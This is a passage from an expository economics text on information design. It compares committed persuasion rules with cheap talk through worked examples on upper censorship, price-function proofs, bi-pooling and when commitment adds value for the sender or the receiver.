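| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.503 |
| 1 (full disclosure) | none | 0.500 |

At the best cutoff, the revealed states contribute 0.014 to the average and the pool contributes 0.75 × v(0.625), or 0.513. Cheap talk yields 0.5, because a sender who isn't bound by a rule and wants a higher estimate in every state cannot move the estimate from the prior mean.

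The gain from the best rule is modest, about 5 percent. An error in the cutoff also matters little, unlike in the threshold case. A cutoff of 0.2 or 0.3 instead of 0.25 lowers the sender's payoff by less than 0.001.

### When upper censorship is best

Kolotilin and colleagues prove that upper censorship is optimal for every prior density if v is S-shaped, and that if v has any other shape, a different rule does strictly better for some prior. Their definition of S-shaped includes curves that are convex or concave throughout, for which the cutoff is at one end of the range. A designer who is sure that v is S-shaped therefore needs to know the prior only to choose the cutoff, not the form of the rule.

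In the outside-option model, v is S-shaped whenever the density of the option's value has a single peak. The cutoff falls when the option becomes less attractive, because the receiver is then easier to persuade and needs less information. Likewise, in the threshold example, if the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the sender pools every state above 0.2 and the receiver acts 80 percent of the time.

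The result extends to a sender who also cares about the receiver. Suppose that when the receiver accepts, the sender gets 1, plus ρ times the receiver's net gain, so a higher ρ means the sender cares more about the receiver. Upper censorship is then optimal for every ρ and every prior if the logarithm of the option's density is concave, as it is for many standard distributions. A higher ρ raises the cutoff. In the example with density 6x(1 − x), the cutoff rises from 0.25 at ρ = 0 to about 0.42 at ρ = 1.

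The all-or-nothing pattern also appears in this model, but only for one family of densities. If the option's value has an exponential density that decays at rate λ, full disclosure is best when ρ is above λ, and silence is best when ρ is below λ. For any other density, the best rule lies strictly between full disclosure and silence for some prior and some ρ.

Kolotilin and colleagues apply their theorem to media censorship. Each news outlet approves of the government if the government's quality is above the outlet's standard and criticises it otherwise. Readers who can see every outlet learn the government's quality exactly. If the government bans all outlets with standards above some cutoff, readers still learn the quality when it is below the cutoff, but above it they learn only that every surviving outlet approves. This policy is upper censorship. Under the theorem's conditions, a government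 that wants support gains nothing by also adding noise to the news or founding new outlets.

When the state takes only a few values, the best cutoff can fall partway through the probability of one value, and the sender then has to randomize at that value. The prosecutor does this when he pools 3/7 of the innocent defendants with the guilty and reveals the rest. In *On Monotone Persuasion*, Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024) study rules that may not randomize or reverse the order of states. With an S-shaped payoff, the best such rule is still upper censorship at the same cutoff state, which the sender either reveals or pools entirely.

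If the rule need not preserve the order of the states, a sender who cannot randomize can sometimes get nearly the same effect as randomizing. Kolotilin and colleagues give an example with the states 0, 1 and a value just above 0. The best non-random rule can be to pool 0 with 1 and reveal the state just above 0. The two low states are almost the same to the receiver, so the sender can use the small difference between them in place of randomization.

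A regulator might also require the sender to disclose a minimum amount of information, or privacy law might set a maximum. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) adds both kinds of limit to the problem and solves it for an S-shaped payoff. When neither limit applies, the solution is upper censorship.

### Proving that a rule is best

The tangency condition finds the best cutoff, but it doesn't rule out a better rule of some other kind. For that one can use a second curve, p(m), which must be convex and must never fall below v. Under any rule at all,

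average of v(m) ≤ average of p(m) ≤ average of p(ω).

The first inequality holds because p is never below v. The second holds because p is convex, so its average is highest under full disclosure. No rule can therefore give the sender more than the average of p over the prior, and any rule that achieves this average is optimal.

In the S-shaped example, let p equal v up to 0.25 and then continue along the straight line that is tangent to v at 0.625. The line's slope is 1.41, which is steeper than the slope of v at 0.25 (1.125), so p is convex. The line stays above v from 0.25 to 1, except where they meet at 0.25 and 0.625. The average of p over the uniform prior is 0.526, which equals the sender's expected payoff under upper censorship, so no rule can do better than upper censorship.

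The name *price function* for p comes from *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019), which treats the sender as a consumer buying posterior beliefs, with the prior as her endowment. *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) uses a similar analogy with a producer. The states are raw materials, and each message combines some of them into a product worth v(m). Prices for the materials are high enough if no product is worth more than the materials in it cost. If, at such prices, the total value of the products equals the total cost of the materials, the production plan cannot be improved.

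In the threshold example, let the price p(ω) be 0 for states up to 0.4 and (ω − 0.4)/0.3 above that. This curve is convex, never falls below the payoff, and averages 0.6, which confirms the earlier result. A state of 0.7 has a price of 1 because the receiver acts even when that state is disclosed on its own. A state of 1 has a price of 2 because pooling it with a state of 0.4 gives an average of 0.7, so the receiver acts in both. States below 0.4 have a price of zero because the sender gains nothing from them.

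A rule is best if some price function matches its payoff. Failing to find such a function shows that the rule is not best only if the best rule is guaranteed to have one. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that this guarantee holds when the payoff cannot change arbitrarily fast as the receiver's beliefs change. For payoffs that depend on the posterior mean, Dizdar and Kováč found weaker conditions in 2020. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) uses their theorem as an exact test of which information is best for a buyer, and *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) uses it to find the policy of an intermediary who decides what information to pass on.

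### When the best rule pools separated states

In the continuous-state examples so far, the best rules have been monotone. They divide the range of states into intervals and single points and report which one the state belongs to. Dworczak and Martini showed that, when the state is continuous, some monotone rule is optimal for a large class of payoffs, including any payoff with no stretch that goes from concave to convex and back to concave. For other payoffs, the best rule may have to give the same message to states that are far apart.

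Suppose the state is uniformly distributed. The receiver takes a small step if its estimate of the state is at least 0.4 but below 0.7, and a large step if the estimate is at least 0.7. The sender gets 1 from a small step, 1.5 from a large step and 0 if the receiver takes no step.

| Rule | Sender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Reveal every state | 0.75 |
| Say nothing | 1 |
| Best monotone rule, with one cut at 0.8 | 1.1 |
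| Best rule of any kind | 1.167 |

The monotone rule gives the large step to the top 20 percent of states and the small step to the rest, which average exactly 0.4. The top group averages 0.9, well above the 0.7 that a large step requires, so the sender would like to add some lower states to it. But moving the states just below 0.8 into the top group would reduce the lower group's average to less than 0.4.

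The best rule recommends the large step when the state is above 11/15 and also when it is below 1/15. It recommends the small step in between. The states where it recommends the small step average 0.4, and those where it recommends the large step average 0.7. The receiver takes the large step one third of the time. Using the straight line p(m) = (1 + 5m)/3 as the price function confirms that 1.167 is the maximum.

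The sender can also randomize by recommending the large step in every state above 0.8 and in a random sixth of the cases below it, and the small step otherwise. This produces the same two estimates with the same probabilities, and the chance of a large step never falls as the state rises.

Under a rule that Arieli and colleagues call *bi-pooling*, the sender reveals some states exactly and divides the others into intervals, each of which leads to at most two estimates. They prove that some rule of this kind is optimal whenever the sender's payoff depends on the posterior mean of a continuous state.

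The sender never needs a third estimate within an interval. Suppose an interval leads to three estimates, and the feasibility test leaves some room throughout its interior. The sender could then shift a little probability from the middle estimate to the outer two, or the other way round, without changing the average. Its payoff is linear in these probabilities, so if one shift lowers the payoff, the opposite shift raises it. If neither shift changes the payoff, the sender can keep shifting without loss. The list of candidates can't get any shorter, because every bi-pooling distribution of estimates is the only optimum for some payoff.

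The number of actions available to the receiver also limits how many estimates an optimal rule needs. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows that if the receiver has k actions, some optimal rule leads to at most k estimates, even when the state has several dimensions.

A rule that recommends a large step in the worst states may be hard to defend in practice. Arieli and colleagues mention that a bank might sue a rating agency that rated it below a bank with riskier assets, and that such ratings would encourage banks to take unnecessary risks. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk doubt that a bank regulator could credibly randomize its stress-test scores. In the example above, restricting the sender to a monotone, non-random rule lowers its payoff by 0.067, or about 6 percent.

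Kolotilin and colleagues show that when the payoff is concave, then convex, then concave, the best monotone rule pools the states at each end of the range and reveals those in the middle. The middle region can shrink to nothing, leaving a single cutoff or no disclosure at all. In the media example, this happens when society is polarised, with two peaks in the distribution of citizens' positions. The government then either censors every outlet or permits only one, with a moderate standard.

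### Several facts at once

The sender's payoff may depend on the receiver's estimates of several things, such as the qualities of a product or the effects of a policy. The feasible distributions of estimates are still the mean-preserving contractions of the prior, but the pools can be areas, lines or more complicated shapes. Wang extends the bi-pooling result to this case. If the boundaries of the pools have zero probability under the prior, the counterparts of bi-pooling rules produce at most d + 1 estimates within a d-dimensional pool, which means two on a line and three in a plane. Without this condition, Wang finds that a similar requirement is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

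In Wang's example, a seller knows two qualities of a product, each independently uniform between 0 and 1. The seller's payoff is the buyer's two estimates multiplied together. The best rule reveals only the sum of the qualities. A buyer who hears that the sum is 1.2 estimates each quality at 0.6, so the seller gets 0.36. The seller's average payoff is 7/24 (about 0.292), compared with 0.25 under either full disclosure or silence.

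The product of two numbers equals a quarter of the square of their sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference. The payoff is therefore convex in the sum and concave in the difference, so the seller wants to reveal the sum and hide the difference. Dworczak and Kolotilin find the same conflict in a broader class of two-dimensional problems with quadratic payoffs, where the best rule may reveal a weighted sum instead.

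All these methods work only when the receiver's estimate summarises everything that matters to the sender. According to *Persuasion and Matching*, economists understand far less about the general case, in which the whole distribution of beliefs matters.

### Committed intervals and cheap-talk intervals

A committed rule and a cheap-talk equilibrium can both divide the range of states into intervals, but the cuts fall in different places. A committed sender chooses the cuts that maximize its average payoff, whereas without commitment each cut must fall at a state where the sender is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages.

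The uniform-quadratic sender with b = 0.05 would disclose everything if it could commit to any rule. But if the reporting form has only three boxes, even a committed sender can report only three intervals, and the best cuts are 1/3 and 2/3.

| | Cuts | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to three intervals | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.0093 | 0.0118 |
| Cheap talk with three intervals | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

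The two conditions for a cut look similar. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk show that at the best single cutoff for a committed sender, the tangents to v at the two estimates cross. For this sender, v is m² apart from a constant, and the tangents cross halfway between the estimates. The committed cut c therefore satisfies

c = (lower estimate + higher estimate)/2,

whereas the free sender's cut satisfies

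c + b = (lower estimate + higher estimate)/2.

The bias appears only in the second equation. A free sender at the boundary takes the receiver's two responses as given and asks which is closer to its ideal. A committed sender accounts for how moving the boundary changes both responses in every state that leads to them. The bias drops out of that calculation because no rule can change the average action.

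Without the commitment, the sender would not always follow the committed cuts. If the receiver trusted the form, a sender who saw a state between 0.283 and 0.333 would tick the middle box instead of the lowest, and one who saw a state between 0.617 and 0.667 would tick the highest box instead of the middle one. The binding rule has to prevent misreporting in these two bands, which together contain 10 percent of states.

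The sender has a much stronger incentive to misreport under upper censorship. In the S-shaped example, a sender who sees a state just below 0.25 gets a payoff of 0.156 by following the rule, but would get 0.684 by claiming that the state was in the pool. A sender who sees any other state below the cutoff has the same incentive, whatever the cutoff. In the three-box example, a sender not bound by a rule can still convey some information by moving its cuts down, but writing those lower cuts into a binding form would needlessly reduce both parties' payoffs by 0.0067 per decision.

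## Checking whether commitment adds anything

Binding an adviser to a reporting policy takes effort, so it helps to check whether the sender gains from it. The *value of commitment* is the sender's best payoff under a committed policy minus its best payoff in any cheap-talk equilibrium. For the prosecutor, it is 60 percentage points in the conviction rate. In other cases it is zero, and the sender does just as well with cheap talk. Several tests can determine whether the value is zero, often without solving for the cheap-talk equilibria. All of them consider only the sender's payoff.

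### When the receiver would comply anyway

The quickest check is to imagine that the sender simply asks for the action it wants. For settings with finitely many states and actions, Kamenica and Lin group the states by the sender's favourite action and check whether a receiver who knew only which group the state was in would choose that group's action. If the receiver would do so for every group, the sender always gets its favourite action by asking for it, and no binding rule can improve on that.

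This works even if the two parties share no goals. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the judge would convict everyone without any information, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from committing to a rule.

To see how often commitment is worthless, suppose both parties' payoffs are independent random numbers. A receiver who learns which group the state is in is then equally likely to favour any of the |A| available actions, so she complies with probability 1/|A|. If every action is the sender's favourite in some state, there are |A| groups, and she complies in all of them with probability 1/|A|^|A|. An action that is never the sender's favourite adds no condition, so commitment is worthless in at least 1/|A|^|A| of payoff profiles. Kamenica and Lin prove that this share converges to 1/|A|^|A| as the number of states grows. The limit is 25 percent with two actions,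 3.7 percent with three and 0.4 percent with four.

These figures suggest that an adviser that is not committed to a reporting policy is much more likely to get everything it wants when the decision is a yes or no than when the decision-maker has many options. They cannot be used to predict how often real advisers need commitment, because an adviser's payoffs are rarely independent of the decision-maker's.

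### Looking for randomization in the best rule

When there are only a few states, commitment can be worthless even though the sender falls short of its ideal payoff. Kamenica and Lin's main theorem covers these cases too. With finitely many states and actions, commitment generically has no value exactly when some best committed policy uses no randomization, so the state determines the message. "Generically" means that the result can fail only for coincidental payoffs, such as exact ties, which have probability zero if the payoffs are random.

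One direction of the argument starts from a best rule that does not randomize:

1. Each message tells the receiver that the state is in a particular group. Barring ties, one action is strictly best for her given that group, and it remains best if her belief shifts slightly.
2. Suppose that in some state the sender would prefer the action that follows a different message.
3. The sender could change the rule to send that other message in that state with a tiny probability. The receiver's beliefs would barely move, so she would respond to every message as before, and the sender's average payoff would rise.
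4. This is impossible, because the rule was already the best one. No such state exists.
5. In every state, then, the sender likes the prescribed message at least as much as any other message in use. It would follow the rule without being bound.

A rule that the sender would like to break is usually not his best one, as full disclosure by the prosecutor shows. Under full disclosure, a judge who hears "guilty" is certain of guilt, but she needs a belief of only 0.5 to convict. The prosecutor can therefore label a few innocent defendants "guilty" without losing any convictions. He gains by mislabeling more of them until he reaches 3/7 of the innocent, where the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Because he wants to misreport, his best rule randomizes and he needs to be bound to it.

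For the other direction, suppose a free sender can match the best committed payoff. The receiver would mix between two actions after a message only if she were indifferent between them. The sender would have to be indifferent too, since otherwise the receiver could pick the sender's favourite of the two and raise the sender's payoff above the supposed maximum. Kamenica and Lin show that, barring coincidences, a committed sender could then gain by splitting the message into two that leave the receiver indifferent but give the sender a strict preference. The receiver must therefore respond to each message with a single action. Since the sender strictly ranks the actions in each state, all the messages it sends in a state must lead to the same action, so it can replace them with one message.

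Kamenica and Lin also show that commitment is generically valuable if the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium requires the sender to randomize. The converse is false. For example, a prosecutor limited to cheap talk gains nothing from randomizing but would gain a great deal from commitment.

These tests don't measure how much commitment is worth. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.5 and the judge convicts only if she is at least 99 percent sure. Cheap talk produces no convictions, full disclosure produces 50 percent and the prosecutor's best rule produces 50.5 percent. Randomization adds half a percentage point over full disclosure, while commitment adds 50.5 points over cheap talk. Kamenica and Lin construct cases like this one and opposite cases, in which randomization adds a lot and commitment very little.

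Their main application is to school grades. Some of a student's attributes, such as ability, matter to employers or to the school, while others, such as birthday, don't. A grading scheme is *fair* if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade. A school that wants to randomize can let grades depend on irrelevant attributes instead of tossing coins. If 30 of 100 students are strong and employers hire anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong, the school can copy the prosecutor by giving an A to all the strong students and to 30 of the 70 weak ones, chosen by birthday.

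The theorem then implies that a school gains from committing to a grading policy exactly when its ideal scheme is unfair. Some schools make looser commitments. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, for example, caps the average grade in a course at B+. If such a cap improves on discretionary grading, full commitment must too, so the school's ideal scheme is unfair. But a cap is only weak evidence of unfairness because, as Kamenica and Lin acknowledge, a school might also want one to stop professors from giving high grades to avoid complaints, or to help employers agree on what grades mean.

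### When the sender's payoff ignores the state

If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, a graph shows how much the sender gains from commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good, the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo, whichever reform is good.

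A think tank that can commit recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and in a third of the cases where it is bad. Otherwise it recommends reform 1. A recommendation of reform 2 is right with probability 3/4, which is just enough for the lawmaker to pass that reform. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 in two thirds of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 5/3.

Without commitment, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Both recommendations are credible only if they give the think tank the same payoff. In its best cheap-talk equilibrium, it makes the same recommendations at the same rates as with commitment, but the lawmaker, who is indifferent after hearing "reform 2", passes that reform only half the time and otherwise keeps the status quo. Each recommendation is therefore worth 1 to the think tank, and the value of commitment is 2/3.

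Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a free sender can achieve a payoff above what silence gives it if and only if some reporting policy provides at least that payoff after every message. A committed sender maximizes its average payoff over the messages, whereas a free sender can do no better than the highest payoff it can guarantee after its worst message. Full disclosure guarantees the think tank a payoff of 1. No policy guarantees more, because every policy has some message that doesn't raise the probability that reform 2 is good. The free sender then has to make the more attractive message less informative until it is worth no more than the other.

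The graph's horizontal axis is the probability that reform 2 is good. The think tank's payoff is 1 up to a probability of 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upward. Commitment lets the think tank join any two points on the graph with a straight line, which gives the concavification. Under cheap talk the lines must be horizontal, because all messages must be worth the same to the think tank. These lines raise the middle section from 0 to 1 and produce the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve that is never below the payoff and never rises after falling.

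| Prior probability that reform 2 is good | Silence | Cheap talk (quasiconcave envelope) | Commitment (concavification) | Value of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The value of commitment rises as the prior approaches 3/4 and drops to zero there, because the lawmaker then passes reform 2 without any advice. Lipnowski and Ravid show that this pattern is general. With finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, either a sender who cannot commit already gets the highest payoff possible under any belief, or commitment makes the sender strictly better off.

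The lawmaker's mixing is also inefficient. When he hears "reform 2" he is indifferent, so passing it every time would help the think tank without making him worse off. According to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), this inefficiency is typical when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. Under that paper's assumptions, any cheap talk that affects the receiver's action is inefficient.

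### When the sender's payoff has no jumps

The payoffs of the prosecutor and the think tank jump when the receiver's belief crosses a threshold. If the sender's payoff is instead a continuous function of the receiver's belief, and the states and actions are finite in number, commitment has no value. Lipnowski proved this in a 2020 working paper. Kamenica and Lin give an example with two equally likely states:

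| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff in state 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sender's payoff in state 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver switches from action 1 to action 2 when the probability of state 2 reaches 1/3, and to action 3 when it reaches 2/3. At each of these beliefs, the sender is also indifferent between the two actions, so its payoff doesn't jump.

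The sender's best rule is to send message A always in state 1 and half the time in state 2, and message B otherwise. This gives it an average payoff of 1, compared with 1/2 from either full disclosure or silence. The sender doesn't need to be bound to this rule. Suppose the receiver responds to A by choosing actions 1 and 2 equally often, and to B by choosing action 3. Then the sender is willing to randomize in state 2, where both messages are worth 1 to it, and prefers A in state 1, where A is worth 1 and B is worth −2. The receiver's mixing makes the rule credible, as the lawmaker's did, but here it doesn't lower the sender's payoff.

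The word "generically" in the randomization test excludes coincidences like this one. Kamenica and Lin note that the sender's payoff is continuous for a zero share of payoff profiles. Cases close to this example still matter in practice, because the value of commitment stays close to zero when the changes to the payoffs are small enough.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, extends the result to other problems in which one party can commit, such as designing a contract. He proves that commitment has no value if, for every policy close to the best one, the receiver has a best response that would also give the sender its maximum payoff under the best policy itself. The example meets this condition. If the sender uses A slightly too often or too rarely in state 2, the receiver responds to A with action 2 or action 1, and either response gives the sender the same payoff under the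 original rule. The prosecutor's rule fails the condition because if he labels slightly too many innocent defendants "guilty", the judge acquits everyone. Hancart also proves that the condition holds whenever the committing party's payoff is continuous and the other party has finitely many pure strategies.

### Why the uniform-quadratic sender is different

The uniform-quadratic sender seems to contradict these results. Its best rule, full disclosure, does not randomize, and its payoff is continuous in the receiver's beliefs, yet at b = 0.05 commitment cuts its loss from 0.0184 to 0.0025.

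When the receiver has finitely many actions, the sender can make a rare false report without changing what the receiver does. But this receiver chooses from a continuum of actions, so every false report changes the choice.

Kamenica and Lin illustrate this with a version of the example in which the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If b = 0.6, the sender prefers action 1 to action 0 when the state is 0. The sender could depart from full disclosure by falsely reporting "1" in a small fraction ε of the cases in which the state is 0.

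- In state 0, the sender's average loss falls by ε(b² − (1 − b)²) = (2b − 1)ε, or 0.2ε.
- A receiver who hears "1" now chooses about 1 − ε instead of 1. In state 1 the action was already b too low, so the sender's loss there rises by about 2bε, or 1.2ε.

The harm exceeds the benefit by ε regardless of the bias, so full disclosure is the best rule even though the sender would like to break it in state 0.

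Now suppose the receiver can choose only multiples of 0.1. After hearing "1", it still chooses action 1 as long as the probability of state 1 is at least 0.95, so the sender can make some false reports without changing that choice. Under its best rule, the sender names the wrong state 5 percent of the time. The receiver's estimates are then 0.05 and 0.95, each halfway between two available actions. If the receiver breaks both ties in the sender's favour, it chooses 0.1 and 1.

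| Actions available | Sender's loss under cheap talk | Under full disclosure | Under the best committed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.350 |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.359 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.360 |

On either grid, commitment is valuable and the best rule randomizes, as the theorem predicts. As the grid becomes finer, the benefit of randomizing shrinks to zero, while the benefit of commitment stays close to 0.25. With a continuum of actions, only the benefit of commitment remains. The continuity result fails for a related reason. Hancart's proof takes a sequence of policies that approach the best one and tracks the receiver's response to each. With finitely many pure strategies, the responses must eventually settle on one of them, but with a continuum they can keep changing.

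The randomization test is also unreliable when there is a continuum of states, even if the receiver has only two actions. In the earlier threshold example, the best rule pools all states above 0.4 and does not randomize, yet commitment raises the chance that the receiver acts from zero to 60 percent. The sender can lower the cutoff until the receiver is only just willing to act, so it doesn't need to randomize.

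In such cases, it is better to check whether the receiver is indifferent between actions. Kamenica and Lin show that in finite settings commitment is generically valuable exactly when every best rule leaves the receiver indifferent between actions after some message. Part of this result carries over to a continuous state. If the receiver has finitely many actions and strictly prefers one of them after each message of the best rule, the argument about rare false reports still works, and commitment adds nothing. In the threshold example, the pooled message leaves the receiver indifferent.

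With a continuum of actions, the designer has to compare the payoffs directly, and the gain from commitment may be small. Lipnowski and Ravid study a broker who earns a fee on an investor's trades. Suppose the investor's ideal holding is uniform between 0 and 1, the current holding is 0.5 and the fee is 0.1 per unit. The investor trades only if the estimated ideal is more than 0.1 from 0.5, and then trades only the excess over 0.1. Without commitment, in the broker's best equilibrium, the broker says only whether the ideal is above or below 0.5, and the investor trades 0.15 units. With commitment, the broker's best policy is full disclosure, which raises the average trade to 0.16 units. A broker might reasonably decide that a 7 percent increase in fees isn't worth the trouble of a binding rule.

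### Computing the answer

For a finite problem too large to solve by hand, the committed payoff is much easier to compute than the cheap-talk payoff, because the sender's problem under commitment is a linear programme that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities of recommending each action in each state, and the constraints require the receiver to be willing to follow each recommendation. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 unknowns.

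Cheap talk adds the requirement that the sender, in each state, sends only the messages it likes best among those in use. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that this makes even approximating the sender's best payoff NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof covers only approximations accurate to within 1/113,792 of the payoff range, but they also show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any equilibrium gives the sender more than babbling does. Fast algorithms exist if the number of states is fixed, if the receiver has only two actions or if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state.

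The randomization test avoids this difficulty, because a designer can solve the linear programme and check whether some best rule uses no randomization. The value of commitment is at most the payoff under commitment minus the payoff from silence, since the best cheap-talk equilibrium is at least as good as silence. In an example from Babichenko and colleagues, the sender gets 1 under commitment and 0 from silence, so the bound is 1. The actual value is 1/2, because the best cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender 1/2.

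The linear programme needs a list of all the states, which can be enormous. If an adviser compares 20 products, each good, average or bad, there are about 3.5 billion states. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, show that when the options' payoffs are independent but follow different distributions, computing the best committed payoff exactly is also intractable. They give an efficient approximation that needs only random samples of the state.

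## Working out who gains from the commitment

The value of commitment, as defined so far, counts only the sender's payoff. It is never negative when the sender chooses its own policy, but the receiver may gain, break even or lose.

### Why the sender cannot lose

Take any cheap-talk equilibrium, and let σ be the sender's pattern of messages in it, including any randomization.

1. Before seeing the state, the sender binds itself to σ.
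2. The receiver's equilibrium response was already her best response to σ. She faces the same σ now, so the same response is still best.
3. Each state therefore leads to the same messages and actions as before, and the sender's average payoff is unchanged.
4. If some other rule would give the sender more, it can commit to that one instead.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a broader version that also covers games in which messages are costly or lies are impossible. They replace each message with a recommendation of the action it led to. If several messages led to the same action, the recommendation leaves the receiver with an average of the beliefs those messages produced. An action that is best at each of those beliefs is also best at their average, so the receiver still follows the recommendation. A committed sender can therefore match the payoff it would get in any of these games, and Kamenica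 and Lin describe the payoff under commitment as an upper bound for every communication protocol.

Step 2 assumes that a receiver with several best responses keeps choosing the same one. This is rarely a problem. Kamenica and Lin cite a 2024 result by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin that the sender gets its best committed payoff in every equilibrium of the persuasion game when there are finitely many states and actions, barring coincidental payoffs.

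The guarantee holds only on average over the states. With a constant bias of b = 0.1, a sender without commitment reports whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. If the state is 0.05, the sender gets exactly the action it wants, whereas full disclosure would leave the action 0.1 too low. The sender does better without commitment in states below 0.15 and between 0.45 and 0.65, which make up 35 percent of the range. It still gains from commitment on average because full disclosure helps it more in the other 65 percent than it hurts it in these states.

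### When both sides gain equally

In the same example, the residual variance under cheap talk is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. A sender that can commit discloses everything, which reduces this variance to zero.

| b = 0.1 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, two intervals | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Committed to full disclosure | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Saving | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |

Commitment reduces both parties' losses by the same amount because the sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus b². This holds for any constant bias b, so the two parties have no reason to disagree about whether the sender should commit.

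### When the receiver gains nothing

Under the prosecutor's best policy, the judge is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with no information. Full disclosure would raise this to 100 percent.

The prosecutor's reports are informative, but they have no value to the judge. After "innocent" she strictly prefers to acquit, and after "guilty" she is indifferent between acquitting and convicting. Acquitting is therefore a best response to both messages, and she would do just as well by ignoring them. In general, information has no value to a receiver if the action she would have taken without it is still optimal after every message.

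Without information, the judge wrongly acquits 30 guilty defendants, and with the prosecutor's reports she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones. Her payoff is the same in both cases because it treats these errors as equally bad. If she thought a wrongful conviction worse, she would require a higher probability of guilt before convicting, and the prosecutor would have to adjust his rule to persuade her.

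The prosecutor can take the whole benefit because he knows exactly how much evidence the judge needs. The receiver keeps some of it when the sender is unsure of her threshold. In the earlier example with a private outside option, the sender reveals states below 0.25 and pools the rest. The receiver's average gain from being able to accept the proposal is then 0.127, compared with 0.094 under cheap talk and 0.150 under full disclosure. She gets more than half of the possible improvement over cheap talk, even though the sender designed the policy for its own benefit.

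### When the receiver loses

No policy can leave a rational receiver worse off than she would be with no information, because she can always ignore the messages. She can still lose from the commitment if she would have learned more from cheap talk.

As a worked example, let the state ω be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the sender's ideal action be 0.3 + 0.4ω, so the bias is b = 0.3 and the responsiveness is r = 0.4. The sender and receiver agree on the ideal action at ω = 0.5. The sender wants a higher action than the receiver does when ω is below 0.5 and a lower one when ω is above 0.5, and so thinks the receiver overreacts to the state.

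Suppose the free sender reports "low" for states below a cut c and "high" for states above it. The receiver responds with c/2 or (1 + c)/2. At the cut the sender must be indifferent, so its ideal there has to be halfway between the two actions:

0.3 + 0.4c = (1 + 2c)/4.

The solution is c = 0.5, and the actions are 0.25 and 0.75. This is an equilibrium because the sender's ideal is closer to 0.25 in states below c and closer to 0.75 in states above it. Each interval has length 1/2, so the receiver's loss is (1/2)²/12 = 1/48. No equilibrium has more than two intervals, because the indifference conditions would put the cuts in the wrong order.

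In the lower half, the action minus the sender's ideal is 0.25 − 0.3 − 0.4ω. This miss has mean −0.15 and variance 0.16/48, so the sender's loss, the mean squared miss, is 0.0225 + 0.0033, or about 0.026. The upper half gives the same figure by symmetry. Under silence the receiver chooses 0.5, the miss is 0.4(0.5 − ω), and the sender's loss is 0.16/12, or about 0.013.

| b = 0.3, r = 0.4 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
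|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.0833 | 0.0133 |
| Cheap talk, two intervals | 0.0208 | 0.0258 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.0300 |

Since r is below 1/2, a sender that can commit chooses silence. Compared with the two-interval equilibrium, this halves the sender's loss and quadruples the receiver's.

Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that when the two parties disagree enough, introducing communication helps the decision-maker but harms the informed party. Moving from silence to two intervals in the table has the same effect.

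### Which cheap-talk equilibrium to compare with

The loss in this example depends on what would have happened without commitment. Babbling is always an equilibrium too, and if the two parties would have babbled anyway, committing to silence changes nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the sender's best equilibrium under commitment with its best under cheap talk, so that an apparent benefit of persuasion cannot come merely from switching equilibria. By that standard, the sender with r = 0.4 gains nothing from commitment, because its best cheap-talk equilibrium is already silence. Crawford and Sobel expect the finest equilibrium because both sides prefer it in advance, but that reason fails here because the receiver prefers two intervals while the sender prefers silence.

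I don't think the two-interval equilibrium would be easy to sustain either. Suppose the sender could also say "no comment", and the receiver responded with 0.5. A sender who saw a state between about 0.19 and 0.81 would choose it. The message "low" would then come only from states below 0.19, so the receiver would respond to it with about 0.09. Even a sender who saw a state of 0 would then prefer "no comment", because its ideal of 0.3 is slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0.09. The same happens at the top of the range, and the receiver ends up with no information. To prevent this, the receiver has to treat a refusal to answer as "low" or "high".

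The receiver can lose from the sender's commitment, even compared with the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium. Suppose a ministry has to scrap, pilot or adopt a programme that works with probability 0.2, and an adviser knows whether it works.

| | Scrap | Pilot | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
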